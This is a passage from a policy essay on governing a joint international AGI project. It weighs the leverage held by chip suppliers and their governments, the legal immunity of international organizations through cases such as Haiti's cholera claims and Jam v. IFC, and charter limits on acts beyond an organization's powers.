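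Suppliers' leverage also depends on how much a delay would hurt the project. A project with a Chinese rival close behind might agree to almost anything to avoid waiting six months for chips, while one with no rivals could accept the delay. This is one reason MacAskill wants a monopoly.

Chip factories cost tens of billions of dollars and take years to build, so a manufacturer may not build one if its only customer could force the price down afterwards. MacAskill suggests that governments promise in advance to buy a very large number of chips, which would reassure Nvidia and TSMC. But a project bound by such a promise could no longer threaten to buy nothing. The treaty he proposes would also let both companies buy shares in the project. A share of the profits would give them a reason not to obstruct it, and perhaps put them in a better position to ask for favours.

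### Governments behind the companies

The project would have money, which is mostly what a company wants, but a government may want something money can't buy. A government can also forbid a company to supply the project, however much the project offers to pay.

Companies sometimes choose to cut off a customer. In 2025 Microsoft disabled some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry after allegations in the *Guardian* prompted a review. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith told employees that Microsoft "is not a government or a country" and, like every company, decides what to offer its customers. A cloud company could likewise cut off a joint project if its staff or the public turned against the project.

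*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, describes how governments use companies. Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because new users want to connect where everyone else already is. A state with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut its opponents off (the "chokepoint effect"). SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries messages between banks, has been used for both. The US obtained its records after the attacks of September 2001, and the European Union made it disconnect Iranian banks in 2012.

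Cloud companies track how much computing their customers use, which is why Hausenloy and colleagues would rely on them to enforce MAGIC's monopoly. The US government could use the same records to learn about a joint project's training runs before the other members did.

### The International Criminal Court and Microsoft

The International Criminal Court tries people for war crimes and other grave offences. In February 2025, after its judges issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, President Trump sanctioned its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. That May, the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account. heise online's *Criminal Court* described the court as virtually paralysed.

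Microsoft disputed part of this story. Microsoft (2025) stated that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection and had never stopped serving the court itself. It did not say who had cut him off. Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told British MPs in February 2026 that this had been the court's decision, according to the transcript in the Business and Trade Committee's *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU* (2026). When an MP objected, Milward replied that the court can switch its own users' accounts on and off.

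The answer matters more for judging Microsoft than for judging the risk, since in both versions Khan lost his email because of an American order. Charlie Maynard, one of the MPs, made a similar point when he told Milward that the US government had "a much bigger stick" than any of Microsoft's customers.

The court then planned to replace Microsoft Office with openDesk, an open-source package backed by the German interior ministry, The Stack reported. The plan first became public in October 2025. Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026) reports that the court had stopped using Microsoft's software by September 2026 in case of further sanctions. Vedomosti's *Microsoft отказался от сотрудничества с МУС из-за ограничений США* (2026) instead reports that Microsoft ended the relationship because of US restrictions.

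In October the US extended its sanctions to the whole International Criminal Court. *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions* (Lee, 2026) reports that American companies have six months to end their business with the court and that Secretary of State Marco Rubio expects allies to join in. According to *Америка бьет по Европе* (CNews, 2026), the Dutch cloud company ProcoliX had already dropped the court for fear of sanctions, so moving to a European supplier did not protect the court from American pressure. *US sanctions* (Anderson, 2026) interviews the scholar Benjamin Thorne, who thinks the US may see the court as "an institutional pilot", which suggests that other organizations could be next.

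The court stopped using Microsoft about eleven months after the first report of its plan to switch, and it was replacing ordinary office software. A joint AGI project could not replace Nvidia's chips or ASML's machines with open-source alternatives. However, the US never joined the court and openly wants to dismantle it, whereas as the project's largest investor it would normally have more to gain from steering the project than from wrecking it. The threat of a cut-off would be most useful to the US after it lost an important vote.

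A project could ask for some protection in its contracts. Milward told the MPs that Microsoft had promised to defend its government customers in American courts, and that it sells a service that can run for a time without connecting to Microsoft. Neither would help much against a determined government, since a court case could take longer than an intelligence explosion, and disconnected computers eventually need updates and spare parts.

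### Suppliers as a check

The project's dependence on its suppliers makes them dangerous, but they could also use it to restrain the project or the country that dominates it. MacAskill would make the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany founding members because their place in the supply chain gives them hard power as well as votes. He imagines a group of democracies agreeing among themselves before negotiating with the US. They could then threaten to withhold chips or lithography machines, or to supply China instead. He acknowledges that such threats sound unlikely today, but thinks they might not need to be very credible because his plan requires so little of the US.

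Cutting off hardware supplies would take time to work. If the Netherlands stopped exporting new lithography machines, existing factories would keep producing chips, and the shortage might not appear for a year or more. Refusing to repair machines already in use would have an effect sooner. If South Korea stopped selling memory, chip production would probably suffer within months. A cloud company can cut off a customer in minutes. Because the largest cloud companies are American, the US has the quickest methods, while its smaller partners have mostly slow ones and would be at a disadvantage in a sudden crisis.

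The computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. A project that had to match that pace would have only a quarter of the computing power it needed after fourteen months without new chips, which would be disastrous in a race. If all its rivals were banned, the project could carry on with the chips it had, so the exclusive mandate would weaken the suppliers' check on it too.

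The smaller states may not be free to use their power. In 2019, under American pressure, the Dutch government did not renew ASML's licence to ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China. The Dutch government would find it much harder to withhold machines from the US, which supplies some of the machines' parts and helps to defend the Netherlands.

MacAskill and Hadshar pointed out in Forethought's note on world government that outside suppliers would have less leverage over a joint project that included the whole supply chain. If the supplier states joined, they would check the project as members rather than from outside. The Netherlands might then defend itself against the US, but it would share in the project's profits and so have less reason to defend Brazil or India against the project. Supplier states are therefore a better safeguard against one member taking over than against all the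 members abusing their power together.

MacAskill's founding group would not quite contain the whole chip supply chain, because it leaves out Taiwan. Taiwan would be the strongest outside check in principle, but it would be very reluctant to refuse the US anything because it relies on American weapons to deter a Chinese invasion. China also has some leverage. In October 2025 it announced export controls on rare-earth metals that covered their use in advanced chips, but suspended them within weeks as part of a trade truce.

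Giving more suppliers a veto would also make interruptions more likely. If four essential suppliers each had an independent 5% chance of stopping deliveries in a given year, for good reasons or bad, the project would have a 19% chance of losing at least one. The treaty could reduce this risk by requiring supplier states to keep delivering unless an independent panel found that the project had broken its rules. The panel would have to decide within days, and the US would have to accept the same limits on its cloud companies.

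### How long the chokepoints will last

Suppliers have this power only while nobody can replace them. China is trying hardest to do so, and one of its largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, gives some idea of its progress. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate the site's capacity. They counted the cooling units on the buildings, estimated how much heat these could remove, and inferred from that how much power the computers could use. They then used Huawei's sales figures to estimate which chips were inside.

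The result was computing power equal to about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects growth to 141,000 H100s by early 2028, less than double in 18 months. On its recent trend, the record for the largest data centre would grow about sixfold in that time.

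China's main obstacle is a shortage of chips, not electricity. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, say its rapid construction of power plants could help it narrow the gap with the US. In a study of Huawei's plans, Epoch AI estimates that the company will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Memory is the tightest bottleneck. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028, and even if it smuggled in ten times China's own supply of memory that year, it would reach only about 11%. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese versions of the most advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

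The US could end the shortage much sooner by selling China more chips. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

A small share of the world's computing power can also be enough to train a dangerous model. If each H100-equivalent performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a training run of 10²⁷ operations, the threshold in MacAskill's treaty, would take just under a year on Horinger and less than four weeks on Colossus 2. Huawei's less mature software would probably widen this gap in practice, but the chokepoints would only delay a Chinese run of that size.

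The chokepoints should hold for the rest of the decade if progress continues at its present pace and governments keep their export controls. An intelligence explosion could shorten that period. The project's AI might find ways to get more out of its existing chips or help design machines that compete with ASML's, although someone would still have to build the factories. Supplier states would have the most bargaining power before the project developed AGI, so they would need to secure their safeguards in the founding treaty rather than count on winning them when the temporary terms expired.

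## Immunity from courts

Safeguards in a founding treaty are of little use unless somebody can enforce them. People usually enforce legal promises by suing, but most international organizations have immunity, which means national courts may not hear claims against them or seize their property. The founders of a joint AGI project would almost certainly want the same protection for it.

The main reason for immunity is to stop the host state from controlling an organization through the courts. Every organization sits on some country's territory, and without immunity that country's judges could freeze the organization's bank accounts, demand its files or order it to stop work. August Reinisch's *Third report on the settlement of disputes* (2025) lists this danger among the policy reasons for immunity, along with organizations' need to work independently. He prepared the report for the International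 Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts that drafts and clarifies international law.

### Where immunity comes from

Immunity comes mainly from treaties. According to Mondaq's *Arbitrations involving international organisations*, states negotiate it for each organization, so it varies with the organization's work. NATO has very broad immunity. The World Bank's founding treaty allows some lawsuits, largely because investors would hesitate to lend to a borrower they could not sue.

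The UN Charter gives the UN the immunities it needs for its purposes. The 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations goes further, protecting it from "every form of legal process" unless it expressly waives its immunity in a particular case. Organizations also sign headquarters agreements with their host states, which cover matters such as when local police may enter the building. National statutes determine how much immunity judges must recognize. These statutes are important in the United States, which never joined the 1947 convention on the UN's specialized agencies, as the Transnational Litigation Blog's *U.S. Immunity of International Organizations Since Jam v. IFC* notes.

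An organization with immunity can still break the law and owe its victims money. Judge Maria Vicien Milburn made this point at an IMF conference on staff tribunals, saying that immunity only prevents national courts from deciding the claim. Even if the UN waives its immunity, a claimant may not get paid, because under the 1946 Convention the waiver does not allow anyone to seize UN property.

Section 29 of the Convention therefore requires the UN to provide other ways of settling disputes over contracts and other private-law matters, such as road accidents. It also covers disputes involving officials who keep their immunity. The UN usually offers arbitration to its contractors and a tribunal to its staff. But section 29 does not specify what happens if the UN offers a victim nothing.

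### Waite and Kennedy

Richard Waite and Terry Kennedy worked for years as programmers at the European Space Agency's operations centre in Darmstadt, Germany. Outside companies employed them and hired them out to the Agency. When the work ended, they sued the Agency, arguing that German law on temporary workers had made them its employees. The German courts held that the Agency was immune.

The two men then complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Germany had denied them access to a court. In 1999 the judges unanimously ruled against them. An important factor was that, in the judges' view, the men had "reasonable alternative means" of protecting their rights, since they could have gone to the Agency's own appeals board or sued the companies that had hired them out.

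The appeals board was a doubtful alternative to the courts because it might well have turned Waite and Kennedy away. It heard disputes between the Agency and its staff, and the Agency denied that the two were staff. Engineers on a joint AGI project could face the same problem, since most of them would work for a contractor under MacAskill's plan.

### Srebrenica and Haiti

In July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces captured Srebrenica, a town the UN had declared a safe area, and murdered about 8,000 Bosniak men and boys. Dutch peacekeepers under UN command had failed to protect them. A foundation representing about 6,000 relatives sued the UN and the Netherlands in the Dutch courts, which held that the UN was immune.

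The European Court of Human Rights agreed in 2013, in *Stichting Mothers of Srebrenica v. the Netherlands*. It reasoned that letting national courts judge military operations authorized by the Security Council could allow individual states to interfere with the UN's most important work. The relatives had no other way to pursue their claims against the UN, but the court held that this did not automatically make immunity a violation of their rights. It therefore treated reasonable alternative means of redress as a factor to weigh rather than a strict condition for immunity.

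The relatives had slightly more success against the Netherlands, which had no immunity in its own courts. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court held it liable for 10% of the losses suffered by the families of about 350 men whom the peacekeepers had made leave the compound, because the judges put the men's chance of survival, had they stayed, at 10%.

The UN's immunity also defeated claims by victims of a cholera epidemic in Haiti. In October 2010, sewage from a camp of Nepalese peacekeepers contaminated a river. The epidemic that followed killed about 10,000 people and made some 800,000 ill. Thousands of victims asked the UN for compensation under section 29. The UN replied in 2013 that it could not receive their claims because considering them would involve reviewing political and policy matters.

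Victims then sued in New York, arguing that the UN could not claim immunity under one part of the Convention while ignoring its duty under section 29. In *Georges v. United Nations* (2016), a federal appeals court disagreed. The Convention makes the UN immune unless it expressly waives immunity, and the judges found nothing that made this depend on the UN meeting its duty under section 29. The UN could therefore fail to meet that duty and still keep the immunity it had received in exchange.

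Later in 2016, Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon apologized to Haitians and announced a $400 million plan to fight cholera and help those worst affected. The plan relied on voluntary donations and had raised only about 5% of the money by 2020, according to the UN's human-rights experts. The UN spent the money it had for victims on community projects, not on individual compensation. The full $400 million would have come to $500 for each person who fell ill, and 5% of it to $25.

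### Jam v. International Finance Corporation

The International Finance Corporation (IFC) is the part of the World Bank Group that lends to private companies. In 2015, residents of Gujarat, India, sued it in Washington because it had helped pay for the Tata Mundra coal power plant. They blamed the plant for property damage, environmental destruction, lost livelihoods and threats to their health, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Jam et al v. International Finance Corporation* (2020).

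American courts at first treated the IFC as completely immune. The Supreme Court rejected this view by seven votes to one in February 2019 (Kim 2019, Lawfare). A 1945 statute gives international organizations the "same immunity" as foreign governments. That immunity was nearly absolute in 1945, but since 1976 American law has allowed people to sue foreign governments over some commercial activities. The court decided that international organizations' immunity had narrowed in the same way.

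The plaintiffs still lost. An American court can hear a claim of this kind only if the claim is closely enough connected to the United States. The plaintiffs pointed to the IFC's decisions in Washington, but the district court found in February 2020 that the conduct at the heart of the complaint had taken place in India. That August it refused to let them add more allegations about those decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Budha Ismail Jam, et al. v. International Finance Corporation* (2020) records that the US government had joined the IFC in opposing the new allegations.

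An appeals court upheld the dismissal in July 2021 for the same reason, according to *Briefly Noted* (2021) in *International Legal Materials*. In April 2022, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a second time. According to SCOTUSblog's *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2022), the plaintiffs had also asked it to decide whether a treaty provision that "actions may be brought against" an organization waives its immunity. After seven years, no court had decided whether the IFC had been negligent.

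Before the 2019 ruling, the *Amicus Brief of International Law Experts* (2018) argued that organizations are too different from states for the same immunity to suit both. But one difference favours the plaintiffs, because people harmed by a foreign government can at least try to sue in that government's own courts, while an organization has only the courts its members choose to create.

The *Jam* ruling would not necessarily apply to a joint AGI project. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out in *Immunity of International Organizations* that an organization's charter can give it wider immunity than the 1945 statute does. The founders could therefore prevent such lawsuits with one clause in their treaty.

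### Whether the members have to pay

If an organization is immune or has run out of money, its victims may turn to its member states. The creditors of the International Tin Council tried this in the 1980s. The Council, based in London, bought tin to keep the price up, and in October 1985 it ran out of money, owing banks and metal traders hundreds of millions of pounds.

The creditors sued the member governments, including Britain's. In 1989 the House of Lords, then the highest British court, ruled that the Council was a separate legal person and that its members did not owe its debts. The judges also refused to enforce rights based on a treaty that Parliament had not made part of British law. The members later settled for £182.5 million, roughly a fifth of the highest estimates of the debt.

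In 2011 the International Law Commission completed articles on the responsibility of international organizations. Under these, membership alone does not make a state responsible for an organization's wrongs. A state may be responsible if it directed or coerced the organization, accepted responsibility, or led the victim to rely on it. Gulati (2024) notes that many people welcomed the articles, while others thought there had been too few cases to base rules on.

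The founders of an AGI project could thus share its profits while risking only what they had invested. That limit on liability might be reasonable for an organization that trades tin, but an AI model that disabled hospitals in twenty countries could easily cause more damage than the project could pay for.

### The Commission's 2026 guidelines

The International Law Commission has since taken up the question of how outsiders can get justice from organizations with immunity. In May 2026 its drafting committee adopted draft guidelines 7 to 12, on disputes with private parties. The committee's chair, Fife (2026), explained the choices behind them in *Settlement of disputes to which international organizations are parties*.

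Under Guideline 9, which is addressed to states, organizations' immunity "is to be respected" to protect their independent and effective work. This includes protection against the enforcement of judgments. Some committee members wanted the stronger "shall", and others wanted "should" because guidelines are only recommendations.

Under Guideline 10, organizations should try to settle disputes when immunity would otherwise prevent settlement, and they should provide appropriate ways of doing so. The guideline is broader than section 29 because it is not limited to contracts and other private-law disputes, but it doesn't guarantee that every dispute will be settled.

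Guideline 11 calls for wider access to courts or to "reasonable alternative means", the phrase from *Waite and Kennedy*. These means may include arbitration and staff tribunals, but they must be effective and must not be arbitrary or deny justice. An organization does not have to waive its immunity or offer every kind of procedure for every kind of claim.

The other guidelines define the scope of the rules. Under them, the parties should take account of any disparity between themselves, and tribunals must meet the standards of the rule of law and human rights. The full Commission adopted the set on first reading on 29 May, the day Fife presented it, and approved the accompanying commentaries on 23 July, according to the International Law Commission's *Daily Bulletin* (2026). UN member states began debating the Commission's report on 26 October, according to the UN Sixth Committee's *Report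 of the International Law Commission* (2026). The Commission normally waits for governments' comments before adopting a final text on second reading.

Even the final guidelines would not bind anyone. They would have given the Haitian victims a better argument, but no court would have been required to hear it. For an AGI project, the guidelines may be most useful as a checklist for the people who write its treaty.

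### Who could sue an AGI project

Suppose a joint project had immunity as broad as the UN's, along with a staff tribunal but no other way to settle disputes.

| Claimant | Could they sue the project? | Whom else could they sue? |
|---|---|---|
| The project's own employee | Yes, in the staff tribunal | Usually nobody |
| A contractor's employee | Probably not | The contractor |
| A person harmed by a model | No | The contractor, or whoever used the model |
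| A company shut down by the ban | No | The government that enforced the ban |
| A non-member state | No | A member state, if both accept a court's jurisdiction |

The employee is in the best position. International organizations have had staff tribunals for nearly a century, and the project could join an existing one, such as that of the International Labour Organization, which hears cases for dozens of other bodies. But staff tribunals mostly deal with pay, promotion and dismissal. At the UN, managers can often pay compensation instead of reinstating someone, normally no more than two years' salary. This would be poor protection for a scientist under MAGIC's terms, which would rule out similar work elsewhere. Managers in a hurry might also be willing to pay that much to get rid of someone who kept raising safety concerns.

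A person harmed by a model would have a much harder time. If the project's AI recommended a fatal dose to a hospital, the patient's family could sue the hospital and perhaps the contractor, but the contractor would probably answer that it had built what the project ordered. If the treaty left out broad immunity, the *Jam* ruling might let an American family sue the project over a service it had sold in the United States. A family in Kenya would have more difficulty, especially if someone else had misused the model there, because an American court might again decide that the case centered on events abroad.

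A company shut down by the ban could sue its own government, which would have passed and enforced the law. It might demand compensation for its data centres, and a foreign owner might have rights under an investment treaty. But a national court could examine only what the national government had done, so the company could not use it to challenge the project's own decisions, such as refusing a licence or moving the compute threshold. Whether anyone could challenge such a decision as going beyond the project's treaty is a separate question.

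A non-member state's main obstacle would be the lack of a suitable court, more than immunity. *Arbitrating disputes with international organisations and some access to justice issues* (2024) explains that international courts are rarely open to organizations because they usually hear only disputes between states. For example, Brazil could not sue the project at the International Court of Justice. Brazil could sue a founding member that had accepted the court's jurisdiction, but the United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s.

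Brazil could let its own courts hear claims against the project, because it would not have signed the treaty that granted immunity. A judgment there would be worth little unless the project had money or equipment in Brazil.

### The host state's advantage

Removing the project's immunity would help these claimants, but also the host state. MacAskill's plan puts about half the project's data centres in the United States. An American judge could order the project to hand over its training records or to suspend a training run while a case continued. This would be a problem even with an unbiased judge, because American law would still govern what the other members could do with their project. In an intelligence explosion, a two-month suspension could matter more than the final judgment.

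The US already has considerable control over immunity within its territory. Under the 1945 statute, the president can limit or withdraw the immunity that the statute gives an organization. In *Jam*, the US government argued in an amicus brief that this immunity follows the immunity of foreign states "as it might be modified over time", so Congress could reduce it by changing the law on foreign governments. Immunity based on a treaty is safer, but under American law Congress can override a treaty with a later statute. Immunity would therefore protect the project better from an ambitious judge than from a president and Congress determined to remove it.

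Keeping full immunity removes the financial incentive that lawsuits would give the project to avoid harming outsiders. Suppose the project could save $5 billion by skipping two months of tests, but skipping them would cause outsiders an expected $8 billion of harm. If nobody can sue, the project saves money by skipping the tests. If victims can expect to recover half their losses, it still comes out ahead, because it saves $5 billion and expects to pay $4 billion. Testing becomes cheaper only if victims can expect to recover more than five-eighths of their losses. Managers may care about safety for other reasons, but the threat of lawsuits can also influence those who don't.

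### Waivers, arbitration and a special tribunal

The treaty could waive immunity only for certain claims. For instance, it could let people sue for compensation if a model injured them or damaged their property, but forbid judges to stop training runs or demand model weights. Claimants could sue in the country where the harm occurred, so that the host state's courts would not hear every case. A statement by the Asian-African Legal Consultative Organization says its member states favour "narrowly tailored waivers where necessary".

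A waiver of this kind would have to be explicit, given how little the IFC's treaty helped the plaintiffs in *Jam*. It would also have to be automatic, because if the board decided each case by an ordinary vote, the US could use its 52% to allow claims that suited it and block the rest. Courts in different countries might also reach different conclusions about the same model.

Arbitration avoids national courts and works well for disputes with chip suppliers and contractors, who can insist on it before they sign. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Optional Rules for Arbitration between International Organizations and Private Parties* (1996) treat an agreement to arbitrate as a waiver of immunity from jurisdiction, but they require the organization to waive its immunity from enforcement separately and expressly. Without that second waiver, a claimant may win an award and be unable to collect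 it.

People harmed by a model would usually have no contract with the project. The treaty could solve this by committing the project in advance to arbitrate with anyone who had a serious claim. Arbitration is expensive, though, so the project would have to pay the costs of poorer claimants. It is also often confidential, which would make it harder for other victims to learn that a model was dangerous.

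A permanent tribunal could publish its decisions and build up experience with the technology. The founders of an international court can open it to private parties. Fife mentions the court of ECOWAS, the West African bloc, where private parties can bring liability claims. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea created a special chamber for disputes over deep-sea mining, where companies as well as states can bring some cases against the International Seabed Authority. But the chamber may not replace the Authority's judgment with its own or declare the Authority's rules invalid. Under a similar limit in an AGI treaty, the tribunal could award a company compensation for a broken contract but could not reconsider the threshold that had put the company out of business.

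Of the three, a tribunal comes closest to protecting outsiders without giving control to the host state, provided no founder can choose most of its judges. Non-member states and their citizens would need the right to bring cases. The judges would need security clearance, their own technical experts and access to test records before the project could delete them. They would also need to act within days in an emergency. A power to suspend a deployment could be very useful, but it would give people a reason to bribe or threaten the judges, so it might be wise to require several judges to agree and to let any suspension lapse after a few weeks.

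The tribunal would also need money to pay victims. If the founders set aside 1% of MacAskill's $1 trillion training budget, the tribunal would have $10 billion, 25 times what the UN tried to raise for Haiti. They should pay the money before the first training run and hold it in several countries, so that neither the project nor any single host state could withhold it after an accident.

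## Charter limits, acts beyond powers and expiry dates

An aggrieved engineer or unpaid supplier mostly wants money, but a member state may have a more basic complaint, that a joint project is doing something its founding treaty never allowed. Lawyers call such an act ultra vires (Latin for "beyond the powers"). The founders could write strict limits into the treaty, including an end date for the project, but they would also need to give somebody the right to enforce those limits.

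A founding treaty usually states the organization's purpose and lists what it may do, and it may also forbid some acts. The constitution of the World Health Organization (WHO) sets the objective of "the attainment by all peoples of the highest possible level of health". It lists 22 functions, the last of which is to take all necessary action to attain the objective. Read literally, this last function could cover almost anything that is good for people.

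Drafters cannot foresee everything an organization will need to do, so courts also recognize implied powers, which the treaty does not mention but the organization needs for its work. Without them, an organization might be unable to respond when circumstances change. But the broader its stated purpose, the more powers it can claim to need, so even a careful list of powers in the treaty may do little to prevent mission creep.

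### How far implied powers reach

After extremists murdered the UN mediator Folke Bernadotte in Jerusalem in 1948, the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the UN could demand compensation from a state responsible for harming its staff. The UN Charter does not mention such claims. In *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), the court decided that the UN could claim for its own losses and for the victims'. The judges reasoned that staff on dangerous missions needed protection and might lose their independence if they had to rely on their own governments for it. They concluded that the UN had this power "by necessary implication", because the power was essential to its duties.

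Hackworth (1949), in *Dissenting Opinion by Judge Hackworth*, agreed with the Court that the UN could claim for its own losses, but disagreed that it could claim for the victims' losses. He argued that the victims' governments could already make those claims, so the UN did not need to. "Powers not expressed cannot freely be implied," he wrote. An implied power had to be necessary to use a power that the treaty expressed.

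The two approaches could give an AGI project very different powers. A treaty might require the project to prevent unsafe AI but not mention inspecting private data centres. Under the majority's approach, the project could inspect them if it could not do its duty otherwise, which might well be the case. Under Hackworth's approach, it could inspect them only if the treaty gave it an express power, such as a power to punish illegal training runs, that it could not use without inspecting. Even judges who followed the majority might hesitate to allow inspections, since entering people's buildings is much more intrusive than claiming compensation.

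The WHO tested the limits of its powers in 1993, when its assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether using nuclear weapons would be illegal, given their effects on health. The Court refused to answer, by eleven votes to three (International Court of Justice, 1996). It relied on the principle of speciality, under which an international organization has only the powers its members gave it for particular common purposes, while states have general powers. The Court accepted that the WHO could prepare for the health effects of a nuclear war, but reasoned that it didn't need to know whether an attack was legal to do so, because the effects would be the same either way.

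According to *Advisory Jurisdiction of the ICJ*, some states had argued for an even narrower rule, under which the WHO could do only what its constitution spelled out, plus whatever was absolutely necessary to achieve those objectives.

The Court's refusal is encouraging for anyone who wants to restrain an organization with a grand purpose. However, the judges relied partly on the fact that other parts of the UN deal with weapons, and on the same day they answered a similar question from the General Assembly. A joint AGI project might be the only international body with authority over advanced AI, in which case nobody could object that it was doing another organization's job.

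### Why acts beyond powers often stand

In January 1959, the assembly of a new UN shipping agency elected a safety committee of fourteen states. The agency's treaty required at least eight of them to be "the largest ship-owning nations". Liberia ranked third by registered tonnage and Panama eighth, but the assembly elected neither. Foreigners owned many of the ships registered in the two countries, and other states argued that the assembly could use its own judgment about which nations qualified.

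The International Court of Justice rejected that argument by nine votes to five in *Constitution of the Maritime Safety Committee of the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization*, because the rule would protect nobody if the assembly could choose the eight without an objective test. The judges settled on registered tonnage, which was practical and certain. In 1961 the assembly dissolved the committee and elected a new one that included Liberia and Panama, but confirmed the measures the old committee had taken.

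The case supports using limits that people can measure. A court could probably decide whether a training run had exceeded 10²⁷ operations, but it would struggle to decide whether a model was "beneficial". Measurable tests can still fail to capture what matters. Under the tonnage test, countries got seats even though their citizens owned few of the ships, and a compute limit may miss a dangerous model trained with little compute.

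The most important opinion for an AGI project concerns money. France and the Soviet Union refused to pay for the UN's peacekeeping operation in the Congo, and the Soviet Union also refused to pay for an earlier force in the Middle East, because they considered the operations illegal. The General Assembly asked whether the costs were "expenses of the Organization" that members had to share. In the International Court of Justice's *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962), the majority answered yes and set out several principles:

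- When the UN can plausibly connect an action to one of its stated purposes, the presumption is that the action is within its powers.
- If the wrong UN body took the action, that is an internal irregularity, and the UN may still have to pay.
- An organization may owe outsiders what its agents promised them, even if the agents exceeded its powers.
- Each UN body must, at least at first, judge the extent of its own powers.

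The last principle follows from the drafters' rejection in 1945 of proposals to give the Court final authority to interpret the Charter. The UN has no procedure like those that allow many national courts to strike down a law.

The same reasoning would help an AGI project that overstepped its treaty. If its director signed a $50 billion chip contract that only the board could approve, the supplier might still be able to demand payment. If the board moved the compute threshold further than the treaty allowed, a court might start by presuming the change was valid, and a later ruling against it could not undo any training the project had already done.

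But an organization cannot rely on winning in court either. The General Assembly accepted the 1962 opinion, but France and the Soviet Union still refused to pay for the UN operation in the Congo. By 1965 the United States had given up trying to take away their votes. Withholding money was a more effective check on the UN than the legal argument. Under MacAskill's plan, only the US pays enough to make withholding money an effective check.

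In 1996 the International Court of Justice pointed out that a majority vote, even one that follows the voting rules, cannot make a resolution valid if it exceeds the organization's powers. This principle would help the smaller founders of an AGI project if they could challenge such a resolution in court.

A joint AGI project and its member states might not be able to get an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice. Only authorized UN bodies may request one, and *Questions & Answers about the advisory procedure* counts five UN organs and 16 agencies. Individual states may not ask because, as *Lawmaking Through Advisory Opinions* explains, opinions should not replace lawsuits between states. An AGI project could ask only if it joined the UN system and the General Assembly authorized it. Even then, its board would have to vote for each request. Such requests are not on MacAskill's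 list of major decisions, so the US could block any of them with its 52% of the votes.

The General Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on the project itself, and the opinion might embarrass the founders. But such opinions are not normally binding, and according to the Court, the body that asked usually decides whether to act on them. They can still be influential. In May 2026 the General Assembly called on all states to comply with the Court's 2025 opinion on climate change (Le Moli 2026, *The Right to Health in the Age of Climate Accountability*).

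A treaty can also make an advisory opinion binding in advance. The International Court of Justice cites as an example the 1946 convention on the UN's immunities, which requires the UN and a member state to accept the Court's opinion "as decisive" in a dispute between them. The founders of an AGI project could copy that clause, but it would not speed up the Court. The judges took four months to answer the 1949 question and nearly three years to answer the WHO's.

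### A court that could say no

The European Coal and Steel Community had much stronger controls. France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg created it in 1951 to put the industries they had needed for war under a common executive, the High Authority. Its treaty took effect in July 1952.

The Community had its own court, which could annul the High Authority's decisions if they exceeded its powers, broke the treaty, ignored an essential procedure or used a power for an improper purpose. Governments could sue, and so could coal and steel companies when a decision concerned them. In its first judgment, in 1954, the court sided with France and struck down a rule that let steel companies depart from their published prices by an average of 2.5%.

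A later case is relevant to MacAskill's plan to hire companies to build AGI. The High Authority had let private bodies run a scheme that made steelmakers share the cost of imported scrap. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged its bill. In 1958 the court annulled the decision, partly because the High Authority had handed over broad discretion that the treaty had entrusted to it. A similar rule would let a contractor write code for an AGI project but not decide which values to train into the model.

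The judges could not normally replace the High Authority's assessment of economic conditions with their own. Judges in an AGI case would probably defer to engineers about safety in the same way. The Community's assembly could force the whole High Authority to resign by a two-thirds vote, but it never did.

The treaty was to last fifty years, and it expired on schedule in July 2002. The members had agreed that the European Community, which already covered most of the economy, would take over the organization's work and assets. The High Authority had merged into the European Commission in 1967, so there was no separate executive left to oppose the expiry. This peaceful ending was unusually easy because the members had a replacement ready and the organization could not resist them.

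### A purpose clause

MacAskill's outline, published by Forethought, gives the project the aim of developing advanced AI "for the benefit of all humanity" while preventing destructive or destabilizing uses. The first half could justify almost anything. If a founder asked for a model that predicted which citizens would join violent protests, the project could say that humanity benefits from public order. The second half might even encourage an attack, because a rival's AI could be destabilizing and the project could claim an implied power to sabotage the rival's data centre. The presumption from 1962 would give the project's lawyers a respectable argument in both cases.

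The draft treaty's preamble is a little more specific. It calls for "safe, secure and beneficial" AGI and defines "beneficial" to include protecting individual rights, which might rule out the protest model. It defines "safe" to require that models be unable to help rogue actors cause catastrophes. That would not obviously cover a member government, which is unlikely to consider itself a rogue actor.

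The founders could use something narrower:

> The project shall develop AI for the civilian uses listed in Annex A. It may exercise an unlisted power only if it could not otherwise do that work. It has no authority to govern any territory or population.

This would exclude the sabotage, and it would exclude the protest model unless the founders had put policing in the annex. The second sentence keeps implied powers but ties them to listed work, much as Hackworth wanted. The project would be less flexible as a result. If a new disease began to spread and Annex A did not mention vaccines, the project would need an amendment before it could help. The founders could allow emergency additions that lapsed after 60 days, but a government that wanted a new weapon might then claim an emergency as a pretext for adding it.

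Another weakness is that the clause binds only the project. Any founder with a copy of the model could still use it to monitor protesters, so the treaty would also have to bind the members.

### A list of forbidden acts

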